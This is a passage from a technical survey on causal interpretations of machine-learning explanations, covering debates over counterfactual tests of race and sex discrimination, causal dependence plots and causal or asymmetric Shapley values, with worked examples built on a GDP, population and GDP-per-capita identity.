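Weinberger also argues that a socially constructed category can be more than its signals. Buyers pay far more for an original painting than for a nearly identical forgery, which is a social fact about how people value art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an experimenter can change the label and see what buyers offer. He makes the same point about Kohler-Hausmann's imagined society, where Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Giving a commoner a cape wouldn't explain why Royals are privileged, but it would show whether pedestrians treat Royals differently.

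This reply works well for résumés, because a name is easy to change on its own, but interviews are harder. Kohler-Hausmann describes a faulty test of sex discrimination in which a man and a woman both arrive in the same dress. Weinberger adds the example of a play, commissioned by academics, in which actors of the opposite sex copied Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures from the first presidential debate of 2016. Many people in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a smile differently depending on who is smiling, so this reaction doesn't show that viewers had not discriminated against Clinton. A fairer test might have the male actor smile less, and then change every other gesture that people interpret in a gendered way. Weinberger accepts that if the list of such gestures has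 no end, the causal question no longer has a clear meaning. He still thinks that giving up causal tests altogether would cripple the law, which has to distinguish rejecting someone because of race from rejecting them out of mere dislike.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend their objection to perceptions of race. Studies of prosecutors typically estimate the average of

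Y(b, x) − Y(w, x),

where Y is the charging decision, b and w are the perceptions that a defendant is Black or white, and x is the rest of the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that x does not mean the same thing in both terms. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may find a clean record surprising for a Black defendant and ordinary for a white one. If the file says that both were arrested in Brownsville, a largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, the location may be surprising only for the white defendant. Giving two people identical records therefore makes them more alike in one respect and less alike in another.

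They support this with psychological research, including a 1996 paper by Kunda and Thagard reporting that people are more likely to interpret a push as violent when the person pushing is Black. They don't reject experiments like the one with résumés, but they want researchers to say which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and to defend that choice as a moral judgement. Weinberger agrees that such judgements are necessary. Leaving out the effect of race on qualifications, for example, assumes that an employer may fairly consider qualifications. The difference in callbacks is real whichever view is right, and the disagreement is about whether to call it the effect of race.

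### One applicant or a whole society

Another reply separates a category from its effects by time. Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed that the relevant cause is a decision-maker's perception of race, starting from the moment of first perception. Gaebler and colleagues (2022) likewise separated prosecutors' charging decisions from earlier arrests. They found similar charging rates for Black and white people with similar files, and noted that their estimate didn't include discrimination at earlier stages.

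Dates help separate causes from constituents. Past discrimination can cause present beliefs about race, which can then affect a later decision, without a loop in the graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that social statuses have causes, since someone may be Catholic because his parents raised him that way. But they argue that past discrimination also shapes what a prosecutor perceives today. Treating the arrest as an earlier stage doesn't remove its influence on how the prosecutor reads the file.

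The difference between individuals and society is a more serious problem for their argument. One woman can apply to maths instead of history without changing what sex means, just as one shopper can buy a loaf without changing the price of bread. The direct effect for her is well defined if everyone else stays the same. A researcher can also average such effects over many applicants by imagining each applicant's change separately.

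Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that we study individuals like Clara only to learn about general relations between categories. This is a good reason not to assume the result would hold in a different society, but it doesn't make the question about one applicant ambiguous. Their objection is stronger against questions that change the whole pattern, such as how sex would affect admission if men and women applied to maths at equal rates. They compare such questions to asking about the causal properties of water after removing hydrogen from the molecule.

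### The code in the column

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply the objection to explanations of models. They imagine that an algorithm denies a mortgage to Nora, a Latina woman with an income of $40,000. According to one explanation, she would have received the loan if her income had been $60,000; according to another, if she had not been Latina.

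The second explanation requires a view of what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that it fits only the view that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated. Weinberger's examples suggest that the explanation doesn't require the biological view, since someone who thinks race is socially constructed can still change a signal of it. Kasirzadeh and Smart's other objection applies whatever race is. Someone has to decide which facts about Nora stay fixed, and different decisions can make the same explanation true or false.

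An engineer could answer that the model receives only a code, perhaps 1 for Latina and 0 otherwise, which anyone can change without changing Nora. Supporters of marginal Shapley values defend changing a GDP figure alone in the same way. The defence is more convincing here because the altered record often describes a possible person. But it applies only to the program, and the code is only a rough record of the category. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) notes that governments have historically defined racial categories, through official statistics, policies and legal standards of evidence. Two columns called "race" may therefore use different definitions.

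### Arithmetic and social constitution compared

| | GDP, population and GDP per capita | Sex and choice of department |
|---|---|---|
| What links the features | An equation | Social practices and shared beliefs |
| How certain the link is | Exact, by definition | Contested |
| Changing one feature in one record | Contradictory | Possible |
| Changing one feature throughout society | Contradictory | May change what the category means |
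| Valid combinations | All those with g = n + r | No equation to list them |
| What more data can show | Nothing about *k* | How often women who apply to maths get in |

A single applicant's sex and department can be fixed independently, but a country's three features never can. Software can reject a country with g ≠ n + r, but there is no reason to reject a woman who applies to maths. Women have applied to maths, and their records help determine what a model predicts for others like them.

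Some social cases do contain an exact identity. Weinberger discusses a lawsuit, analysed by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman in 2020, about whether legal protections based on sex also cover sexual orientation. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man, and a table records the employee's sex, the spouse's sex and whether the marriage is same-sex. If sex has two codes, any two columns determine the third. If we change the employee's sex and keep the spouse's, we get a woman married to a man, whom the employer would not have fired. If we instead keep the marriage same-sex, we get a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would have fired. Doubling GDP is ambiguous in the same way unless we say whether population or GDP per capita stays fixed. Weinberger says that to choose between the two comparisons, we have to ask whether sexual orientation is part of the social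 category of sex and why the law protects sex.

### What a credit to "sex" or "race" means

Suppose a university has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and 60% of the women and 20% of the men apply to a competitive department. A model predicts a 0.2 chance of admission to that department and a 0.6 chance elsewhere, regardless of sex. The average prediction is 0.44, so the prediction for a woman who applies to the competitive department is 0.24 below average. The two versions of the Shapley value divide this difference as follows.

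| Version | Credit to sex | Credit to department |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | −0.04 | −0.20 |

The marginal credit of zero shows that the prediction has nothing to do with sex only if department choice is separate from sex, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny. On their view, some or all of the −0.24 could reflect the social meaning of being female. The conditional credit of −0.04 doesn't measure that part, because it would be the same even if the correlation between sex and department were an accident of sampling.

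How much of the −0.24 belongs to sex depends on what "sex" includes, and no choice of value function can determine that. Whether the model is unfair is a separate question. Someone who thinks a university may fairly set different admission rates for different departments could attribute the whole −0.24 to sex without calling it discrimination.

A nonzero marginal credit for a column called "race" is easier to interpret, because an auditor can show that the program uses the recorded code without having to decide what race is.

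## How does a causal model of the inputs decide what else moves?

If a model uses a country's GDP, population and GDP per capita, the effect of doubling GDP on its prediction depends on how the other two inputs respond. Causal dependence plots, which Loftus and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, take that response from an explanatory causal model, which is a causal model of the inputs with the model's prediction added as one more variable. The analyst supplies the causal model of the inputs, from knowledge of the subject or with software that infers causal graphs from data. This causal model doesn't have to include the real outcome, because the plots describe only the prediction.

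### From a causal graph to a plot

To plot predictions against one feature, an analyst chooses a grid of values for the feature and a table of records. For each record, the analyst works out which background factors, or noise terms, would produce the recorded values under the causal model. The analyst then sets the feature to a grid value, recalculates every feature downstream of it with the same background factors, and runs the predictive model on the result. Repeating this along the grid gives a curve for that record, and averaging over the records gives the main curve. Loftus and colleagues recommend showing the individual curves too, because the average can be flat when the prediction rises for some records and falls for others.

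In a total dependence plot, every downstream feature responds to the change, whereas in a natural direct dependence plot, the method resets them to their recorded values before running the predictive model.

Their main simulation uses parental income P, school funding F and graduates' average starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise,

S = F − P² + noise.

P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.5, and each noise term has a standard deviation of 0.2. Higher parental income raises salaries by raising funding, but it also lowers them directly.

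Suppose a predictive model has learned the second equation exactly and returns F − P². A school with P = 1 and F = 2.1 gets a prediction of 1.1. Without noise, the first equation would give it funding of 2, so its noise term is 0.1. If P rises to 1.2, funding rises to 2 × 1.2³ + 0.1 = 3.56, and the prediction rises to 2.12. If P rises to 1.2 but funding stays at 2.1, the prediction falls to 0.66. Averaged over schools, the total dependence curve is 2P³ − P², which dips slightly at first and then climbs to 4.5. The direct curve is 1.69 − P², which falls throughout.

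Loftus and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on data from this simulation. The regression is linear, but its total dependence plot is curved because funding depends on the cube of income. In the forest's partial dependence plot, income appears to matter little, especially below P = 1. The forest's total dependence plot rises more steeply and is closer to the true total curve. They also tried SHAP plots, which show each record's Shapley value against the feature, and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which add up small changes in the prediction among records with similar values of the feature. Both resembled the partial dependence plot.

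The forest's direct curve rises with income, although the true direct effect is negative. Funding follows income closely in these data, so few schools had high income and low funding, which may be why the forest got the direction wrong. An ordinary check of the forest's errors did not reveal the mistake, because they showed no trend with income or funding. A trend appeared only when Loftus and colleagues varied income through the causal model and let funding change in response.

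### What the theorem covers

A partial dependence plot averages the curves for individual records, while an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows each curve separately. Loftus and colleagues prove that, for the same records and feature, the ICE curves are identical to the natural direct dependence curves, so a partial dependence plot shown with its ICE curves is a natural direct dependence plot.

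Changing income may change funding, but the method then resets funding to its recorded value. Features that aren't downstream of income don't change. The predictive model therefore receives the original record with only income changed, which is the same input it receives for an ICE curve.

In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) noticed that the formula for a partial dependence plot matches one that Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. The plot can therefore show a feature's total effect on the real outcome if the model predicts well, the feature doesn't affect any other input, and the other inputs together block every path created by common causes. They applied this to air pollution and house prices around Boston, assuming that pollution doesn't affect the other inputs. Prices seemed insensitive to nitrogen oxides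 up to a concentration of about 0.67 parts per 10 million and then dropped, though Zhao and Hastie warn that the drop may not be causal.

Loftus and colleagues' theorem requires none of these conditions, but it applies only to the prediction. They describe it as the first universally valid causal interpretation of partial dependence plots. It holds for every causal model of the inputs, including wrong ones, so a partial dependence plot contains no information about how the inputs affect one another.

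The theorem also applies to identities, even though Loftus and colleagues say that varying one feature alone may be undefined when features are mutually constitutive. Formally, an intervention can override any equation in a causal model, including g = n + r. GDP therefore has a natural direct effect of *k* on fₖ, the family of programs that all return GDP per capita for real countries. But we can perform this intervention only on the numbers in the program, as in Janzing and colleagues' defence of the marginal Shapley value.

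### PKA and Erk

Karen Sachs and colleagues measured 11 proteins and lipids in individual human cells, producing a dataset of 7,466 records. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on these data to predict the level of one protein, Erk, and plotted its predictions against the level of an enzyme, PKA. The predictions rose with PKA in the total dependence plot but fell overall in the partial dependence, ALE and SHAP plots.

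The rise depends on the causal graph, which Loftus and colleagues based on a discussion in Ramsey and Andrews's *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model* (2018). Ramsey and Andrews call the correct graph "somewhat unclear". The lipids PIP2 and PIP3 probably affect each other, but the method doesn't allow loops, so Loftus and colleagues kept only the arrow from PIP3 to PIP2. The graph that Sachs and colleagues inferred also has an arrow from another enzyme, PKC, to PKA. Ramsey and Andrews's own algorithm reversed this arrow, and they don't think there is enough evidence to choose a direction. If PKA does affect PKC, then a total dependence plot for PKA should let PKC and everything downstream of it respond.

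Loftus and colleagues say the biology is not their focus, and they didn't compare the curves with an experiment on cells. The example is good evidence that the choice of plot can reverse a conclusion, but it doesn't show that a cell with more PKA would have more Erk.

### x and x²

For a model with the features x, x² and z, Loftus and colleagues propose a causal model in which x causes x². They don't work through an example, but a simple one shows the effect. Let the program be f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − x₂, where the first column contains x and the second contains x². For real records the output is 3x − x², so at x = 2 it is 6 − 4 = 2.

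| View | Inputs when x rises from 2 to 3 | Prediction | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial: x² keeps its recorded value | (3, 4) | 5 | +3 |
| Total: x² responds to x | (3, 9) | 0 | 3 − 2x = −1 |

The partial view gives the wrong sign for the effect of x itself, because it changes x to 3 while holding its square at 4, which is impossible. An ALE plot also gives the wrong sign, because its slope at x = 2 is the average gradient for the first column among records with that value, and that gradient is 3 in every record.

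As with GDP, the partial slope depends on how someone wrote the program. The expression x₂ − x₁² is zero for every real record, so adding *c* times it to the program changes no prediction for a real record. But it changes the partial slope at x = 2 from 3 to 3 − 4*c*, while the total slope stays at −1.

The direction of the arrow hardly matters here, at least for positive numbers, because x and x² determine each other and every valid change follows the same curve. If an analyst instead treats x as the square root of x², raising x² from 4 to 9 raises x from 2 to 3, and the prediction again falls from 2 to 0. The slope is −¼ per unit of x² instead of −1 per unit of x only because the scale of the horizontal axis has changed.

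As Loftus and colleagues say, the link between x and x² is useful even to an analyst who doesn't know how x is related to the feature z. But the analyst still has to assume something about z to draw the plot. If x is age and z is income, a plot that updates the square of age and leaves income unchanged omits any effect that age has through income.

### Two causal models of one country

In the country data, any two of the numbers determine the third, so when GDP changes, there is more than one way to adjust the other two without breaking the identity. Loftus and colleagues mention this case but do no calculations for it. Their definitions do give results for the fₖ programs once we choose a causal model. Two possible models are below, where := means that the right-hand side determines the left.

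| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | *n* has no causes in the model | *n* has no causes in the model |
| GDP | g := n + r | g := n + u |
| GDP per capita | *r* has no causes in the model | r := g − n |

In Model B, *u* is a background factor that is independent of population and has the same distribution as *r* in Model A. Since g − n = u, every undisturbed country has r = u, so both models generate the same data.

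Model A suits an economist who thinks of output as people times productivity, while Model B follows how statisticians calculate GDP per capita. The St. Louis Fed's FRED data page, *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for World (NYGDPPCAPCDWLD)*, gives the World Bank's definition as GDP divided by midyear population. Loftus and colleagues suggest building causal models from known transformations like this one, which would also favour Model B.

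The next table doubles each feature of the example country in turn, which adds 0.3 to its logarithm. The original prediction is 4.

| Intervention | Model A: inputs n, g, r | Prediction | Effect per unit | Model B: inputs n, g, r | Prediction | Effect per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double population | 7.3, 11.3, 4 | 4 | 0 | 7.3, 11.3, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Double GDP | 7, 11.3, 4 | 4 + 0.3k | k | 7, 11.3, 4.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
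| Double GDP per capita | 7, 11.3, 4.3 | 4.3 | 1 | 7, 11, 4.3 | 4.3 − 0.3k | 1 − k |

These results show that a feature's calculated effect depends on which feature the analyst derives from the others, although the paper by Loftus and colleagues doesn't draw this conclusion. For the program that reads *r*, where k = 0, GDP has no effect in Model A and an effect of 1 in Model B. If the analyst instead derives population from the other two, with GDP responding to GDP per capita, GDP has an effect of 0 for every *k*. The analyst can't tell from the data which of these numbers is correct, because all the models fit equally well.

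Intervening on the derived feature still breaks the identity. In Model A, do(*g* = 11.3) deletes the equation for GDP and leaves its causes unchanged, which produces an impossible input whose prediction depends on *k*. Only the prediction is downstream of GDP in Model A, so GDP's total dependence plot is the same as its partial dependence plot. In Model B, the same problem arises for GDP per capita, which is the derived feature there. Intervening on either of the two features that a model doesn't derive leaves the identity's equation in place, so every fₖ returns *r* and the total effect doesn't depend on *k*.

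A total effect that doesn't depend on *k* can still have direct and indirect parts that do. Loftus and colleagues also define a natural indirect dependence plot, which keeps the varied feature at its recorded value and lets only the downstream features respond. In Model A, GDP per capita has a direct effect of 1 − *k* and an indirect effect of *k* through GDP. These add up to 1, but calculating either one uses impossible inputs. In the x² example, the total slope of −1 is likewise the sum of a direct slope of +3 and an indirect slope of −4.

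In other settings, the total effect stays the same. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) considers a model that classifies photographs of faces. A person's youth may affect the photograph directly, or partly through grey hair and glasses. Adding these intermediate steps to the causal model changes the split between direct and indirect effects but not the total effect of youth, because the steps only add detail to what youth already causes. Models A and B differ in what GDP causes, so GDP's total effect changes as well.

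Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables..."*, gives an example in which X₁ and X₂ are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A program returns X₂, so X₁ seems to have no effect on the output. But if X₂ is the product of X₁ and a third random sign, X₂′, flipping X₁ flips the output, even though the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ is the same in both cases. The three signs satisfy an identity like the one for GDP, since any two determine the third. Zhao concludes that the effect of X₁ depends on how X₂ would respond to it, and that their joint distribution doesn't determine this response.

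After choosing the derived feature, the analyst also has to decide how the other two are related. Model B assumes that GDP grows in proportion to population. Another model could keep GDP per capita as the derived feature but have GDP affect population, which rises by 0.6 for each unit of *g*, plus noise. With the right amount of noise, this model generates the same data. Doubling population now leaves GDP unchanged and halves GDP per capita, so population's effect is −1 instead of 0. GDP's effect falls from 1 to 0.4 because raising GDP now also raises population. Unlike the choice of derived feature, the choice between these models depends partly on facts, such as whether new residents add to a country's output.

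### Can software find the causal model?

Loftus and colleagues also show how to learn a causal model from data, using measurements of breast tumours. They used the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables. It deletes a link if the two variables are independent, either on their own or once the values of some other variables are known, then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can. It couldn't determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape, so they drew the plots with an arrow pointing each way and with no arrow. The apparent effect of cell shape on the predicted diagnosis depended on this choice, especially in the total dependence plot.

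This kind of ambiguity is normal because different graphs can imply the same independences. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) notes that most observational datasets don't identify a unique graph. The paper studies recourse, which is advice to people on how to change a model's decision about them, and considers every graph that fits the independences instead of picking one.

An identity between inputs can also make the PC algorithm delete a real causal link. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives an example in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and X determines Y exactly. Y adds no information about Z once we know X, so the algorithm deletes the link between Y and Z. X adds no information about Z once we know Y, so the algorithm also deletes the link between X and Z, which leaves Z with no causes in the graph.

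With the country data, the PC algorithm would return Model A, in which population and GDP per capita both cause GDP, because those two are independent of each other but each is related to GDP. This result depends on faithfulness, the assumption that no independence arises from effects cancelling out. Model B violates that assumption, because population raises GDP per capita by raising GDP and lowers it by the same amount by being the divisor. The algorithm would therefore return Model A even if Model B were true. If population and GDP per capita were even slightly correlated, the algorithm would keep all three links and could not determine the direction of any of them.

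Some researchers have adapted causal discovery algorithms to detect exact relationships, but *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reports that the earlier adaptations can't distinguish graphs within an equivalence class. Other researchers remove the derived variables before running the algorithms.

Berrie and colleagues recommend drawing a graph with every derived variable and everything that determines it, then choosing which variables to study according to the purpose of the analysis. Some derived variables summarise several others, and some standardise one by another. GDP per capita is in the second group, for which they think the real target is usually one of the original variables with the other held constant. Here that would be GDP at a fixed population, whose effect on the prediction is 1. This is a reasonable way to choose a question,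 but it depends on what the analyst wants to know, not on evidence about countries.

### Wrong models and bands

A wrong causal model can produce a misleading plot even if the predictive model is perfect. Loftus and colleagues test this with a variable X that affects two others, M₁ = ½X³ + noise and M₂ = ¼X³ + noise, with an outcome

Y = M₁² + M₂² − ½X² + noise.

The misspecified causal model reverses one arrow, so that M₁ causes X. If a predictive model has learned Y's equation exactly, raising X from 0 to 2 should raise its average prediction by 18. With the arrow reversed, M₁ doesn't respond to the change in X, and the average prediction rises by only 2. The correct and misspecified graphs imply the same independences among the inputs, so an algorithm that uses only independences couldn't detect the mistake.

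As a partial remedy, Loftus and colleagues draw a band that covers the curves from several candidate causal models. For the salary example, they add a model in which parental income doesn't affect school funding. Income's total effect then equals its direct effect, so the band for the exact predictor F − P² runs from −0.56 to 4.5 at P = 1.5. The band's width depends on which models the analyst includes and doesn't indicate how likely any of them is. Loftus and colleagues point out that such bands are not confidence regions.

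A band over Models A and B would be a poor guide to the effect of GDP. It covers slopes from 0 to 1 at *k* = 0, and from 1 to 40 at *k* = 40. At *k* = 1 both models give a slope of 1, so the band for the example country shrinks to almost nothing and the result looks certain, even though Model A's slope comes from running the program on an impossible country. An analyst can avoid this by excluding any candidate model that derives GDP. The other causal models described above give slopes of 0, 0.4 and 1 whatever the value of *k*, and this range accurately shows how much the answer depends on what else changes.

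### Do explanations need causal assumptions?

Some researchers doubt that building a causal model is worthwhile. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the right model can be hard to identify in practice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argues that companies would find it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model of inputs such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and to explain it to the public. It adds that people can use simpler explanations to look for errors in their records, and that it is sensible to treat such errors as independent. This is a good argument for checking a mistyped GDP figure, but it doesn't help a minister who wants to know what else would change if GDP actually grew.

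Loftus and colleagues reply that anyone who wants a causal explanation has to make causal assumptions. They also argue that the possibility of a wrong causal model is not an extra limitation of their method, since partial dependence plots rely on a table of data that may not match the population of interest. The second argument is weak because a total dependence plot needs both a suitable table and a causal model, so it can go wrong in an additional way. Also, someone who uses a partial dependence plot only to learn about the program needs no causal model.

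Their first point is correct, but "assumption" usually means something that could turn out to be false. A researcher could discover whether parental income raises school funding, but no discovery about countries could show whether GDP or GDP per capita is really the one derived from the other two quantities. In the 2023 version of the paper, Loftus and colleagues allow for treating causal models as tools without believing that a true one exists, which fits the GDP identity better. Choosing between Models A and B then specifies the question, so an analyst who reports that GDP has an effect of 1 should also report that population stayed fixed and GDP per capita responded.

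*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) proposes that explanations meant to guide action should also list the variables that nobody may interfere with. In its example, a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a score of 250,000. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient, she may spend 20,000 of her savings. Her score would then fall to 150,000 and she would lose the loan, because the explanation holds only if she leaves her savings alone. For the country under Model A, the corresponding list would include GDP, since the effects of population and GDP per capita are valid only if GDP can still change with them.

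## How do causal versions of the Shapley value divide credit between a feature and its functions?

A Shapley value divides a prediction among all the features, while a causal dependence plot shows how the prediction responds to one feature. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several versions of the Shapley value that use a causal model of the inputs. These versions can disagree sharply about a feature that is a function of others. Suppose someone converts a column of GDP in dollars to euros, and a program uses only the euro column. The credit could go to the dollar column because it is the source of the figure, to the euro column because the program uses it, or be split between them.

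### Setting features instead of revealing them

*Causal Shapley Values* defines the value of a coalition S as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

which is the average prediction after an intervention sets the features in S to the values of the case. Features downstream of S respond, and the others keep their usual distribution. The rest of the calculation is the ordinary Shapley formula, which gives every order equal weight.

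The example country's GDP is 0.2 below average. If the program reads euros, setting either column produces the full drop, so each column gets −0.1. If it reads dollars, setting the euro column has no effect, so the dollar column gets the whole −0.2. The conditional version gives each column −0.1 in both cases.

The Shapley values for population, GDP and GDP per capita depend on which causal model is used. In Model A, GDP is computed from population and GDP per capita. In Model B, population affects GDP, and GDP per capita is computed from both.

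| Features set | Prediction in Model A | Prediction in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| n | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| g | 3.7 − 0.2k | 3.5 |
| r | 4 | 4 − 0.3k |
| n, g | 3.7 + 0.3k | 4 |
| n, r | 4 | 4 − 0.3k |
| g, r | 4 − 0.5k | 4 − 0.5k |
| All | 4 | 4 |

In each model, three coalitions still produce impossible inputs, compared with six for the marginal version. These three contain the derived feature but lack at least one of the two features that determine it. The resulting credits still depend on *k*.

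| Version | Population | GDP | GDP per capita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5k | −0.2k | 0.3 − 0.3k |
| Causal, Model A | 0.25k | −0.1k | 0.3 − 0.15k |
| Causal, Model B | 0.083 + 0.167k | −0.017 + 0.067k | 0.233 − 0.233k |
| Conditional | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.213 |

Under Model A, population's credit depends on *k* half as much as in the marginal version. In an order that sets population before GDP, GDP falls along with population, so the two terms in *k* cancel and population gets no credit. In an order that sets GDP first, GDP stays at 11 when population changes, so population gets 0.5*k*. Each case covers half of the orders, so the average is 0.25*k*.

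The method can also split each credit into a direct part, calculated with the distribution of the other unset features unchanged, and an indirect part, which comes from the change in that distribution. Under Model A, population's credit of 0.25*k* is the sum of a direct part of 0.5*k* and an indirect part of −0.25*k*. The direct part equals the marginal Shapley value.

The paper argues for including indirect effects because people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. In data on bicycle rentals in Washington, 10 October and 3 December 2012 were both about 13°C, and a model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. But 13°C is relatively cold for October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, so they gave the two days different explanations.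 The paper calls these explanations more natural, but leaves it to future user studies to test whether they meet people's needs.

If an analyst doesn't know the causal order of some features, the method lets her put them in one group and say whether their correlations come from hidden common causes or from effects on one another. Grouping *n*, *g* and *r* gives their marginal Shapley values if she assumes hidden common causes, and their conditional ones if she assumes mutual effects. So if she groups them to avoid choosing between Models A and B, she returns to one of the older versions.

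### Revealing causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up Shapley's condition that features with equal contributions get equal credit. They argue that when two features carry the same information and one is known to produce the other, an analyst may want to give the source all the credit. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026), in *Beyond Shapley*, apply the rule to functions by giving zero weight to orders that reveal a function of a feature before the feature itself.

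Model A allows two orders for the country, both with GDP last. In each, GDP per capita gets 0.3 and the other two inputs get nothing. Model B allows only one order, population then GDP then GDP per capita, which gives 0.3 to GDP and nothing to the others. Neither result depends on *k*, because the conditional value function uses only inputs that satisfy the identity.

More generally, a feature gets zero credit if the features before it in the order already determine it, whatever program the analyst is explaining. A derived feature therefore never gets credit, and the attributions depend heavily on which feature is treated as derived. If GDP affects population and GDP per capita is derived, the order is GDP, population, GDP per capita. Population then gets 0.38, more than the whole difference, and GDP gets −0.08.

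Frye and colleagues also allow the reverse rule, which reveals effects before causes to favour immediate causes. Under Model B, the reverse rule gives the whole 0.3 to GDP per capita, the same result as under Model A when causes come first. Under Model A, it gives 0.19 each to population and GDP per capita, and −0.08 to GDP.

Leaving out orders makes the credits sensitive to small changes in the graph. *Causal Shapley Values* illustrates this with a program that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. Each feature gets ¼ when the output is 1. Adding an arrow with zero effect from one feature to the other changes the asymmetric credits to 0 and ½ but leaves the symmetric causal credits at ¼. For the program that reads *r*, switching from Model A to Model B removes all of GDP per capita's asymmetric credit but lowers its symmetric causal credit only from 0.3 to 0.233.

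Asymmetric values can take less computation because many orders give the same result: a feature's credit depends on which features were revealed before it, not on their order. Companeetz and colleagues group the orders that give the same result. In a modified version of a standard test network called Child, 741 billion orders fell into about 2,003 groups per feature, and their program found all the groups in under a second. But this exact method requires a graph in which each feature has at most one parent, so it can't handle a ratio or a sum, which has at least two. For other graphs, they sample orders at random. On Child, 1,000 sampled orders gave an average error of about 8%.

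### Does the original deserve all the credit?

In *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, Gao and Zhao (2024) argue for crediting the source. If an online platform hosts a video and an identical, unauthorised copy, they give all the credit to the original, because an equal split would reward the copycat. Similarly, they credit an accurate forecast to the weather model that produced it, not to the presenter who reads it on television. In their measure, a variable gets credit only for variation that its causes leave unexplained, so an exact copy gets none.

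This argument is persuasive when there is a fact about which one is the copy. Upload dates could identify the original video, and deleting the copy would leave the original in place. A spreadsheet could show that the euro column came from the dollar column. But GDP is the copy in Model A and GDP per capita is the copy in Model B, and we can't tell from the data which model is right.

Even when the original is known, giving it all the credit can hide which column a program reads. For example, the program that estimates energy use as 0.9*g* reads only GDP. Its estimate for the example country is 0.18 below average, and the causes-first rule divides this difference as follows.

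| Causal model | Population | GDP | GDP per capita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.45 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Model B | −0.45 | 0.27 | 0 |

Under Model A, GDP gets no credit, although it is the only column the program reads. An engineer who relied on this result might stop checking the GDP figures for errors. Under Model B, GDP counts in favour of high energy use even though the country's GDP is below average, because it is higher than we would expect from the population alone.

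Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, give an example from health data on 9,932 people in which asymmetric Shapley values credit a variable the model doesn't use. Their causal graph includes a general "blood pressure" variable that determines the systolic and diastolic readings. The general variable isn't a column in the data, and of these three variables, the model that predicts survival uses only the readings. For one person, asymmetric Shapley values gave the general variable a credit of −0.14 and both readings zero, while marginal Shapley values gave the readings −0.05 and −0.04.

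Crediting the source is more useful for an auditor who wants to know how much a sensitive attribute influences a model through other columns. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, and required age, sex, race and native country to come before all other features. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value averaged over people, but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. In the weather example, the presenter doesn't deserve credit for the forecast, but if she misreads it, her viewers will still get the wrong weather.

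### Credit for arrows

Shapley Flow gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph, which can show both the source of a value and the column the program reads. To compare the case being explained with a reference case, it starts at the features without causes and follows the arrows in a depth-first search, updating each feature as it goes. Whenever the search reaches the prediction, every arrow on the path gets credit for the resulting change. The method then averages these credits over the possible orders of the arrows leaving each feature. Wang and colleagues prove that only this method satisfies their extension of Shapley's conditions to graphs. One condition is that the credits on any cut separating the sources from the prediction add up to the full difference between the two cases' predictions.

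*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method, DAG-SHAP. DAG-SHAP intervenes on one arrow at a time by fixing the value that one feature passes to another, without changing the feature's other arrows. It averages over orders in which all arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's credit is the sum of the credits on its outgoing arrows.

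The table applies both methods to the country under Model A, with the average country as Shapley Flow's reference.

| Arrow | Shapley Flow | DAG-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Population → GDP | −0.5k | −0.5k |
| GDP per capita → GDP | 0.3k | 0.3k |
| Population → prediction | 0.5k | 0.5k |
| GDP per capita → prediction | 0.3 − 0.3k | 0.3 − 0.3k |
| GDP → prediction | −0.2k | 0 |

In Shapley Flow, the credits on the arrows into the prediction are the marginal Shapley values, which describe the program. The credits on the arrows out of population add up to 0, and those on the arrows out of GDP per capita add up to 0.3, the same as the asymmetric credits. One graph therefore shows both sets of credits. The credits on individual arrows still depend on *k*, because calculating them requires impossible inputs.

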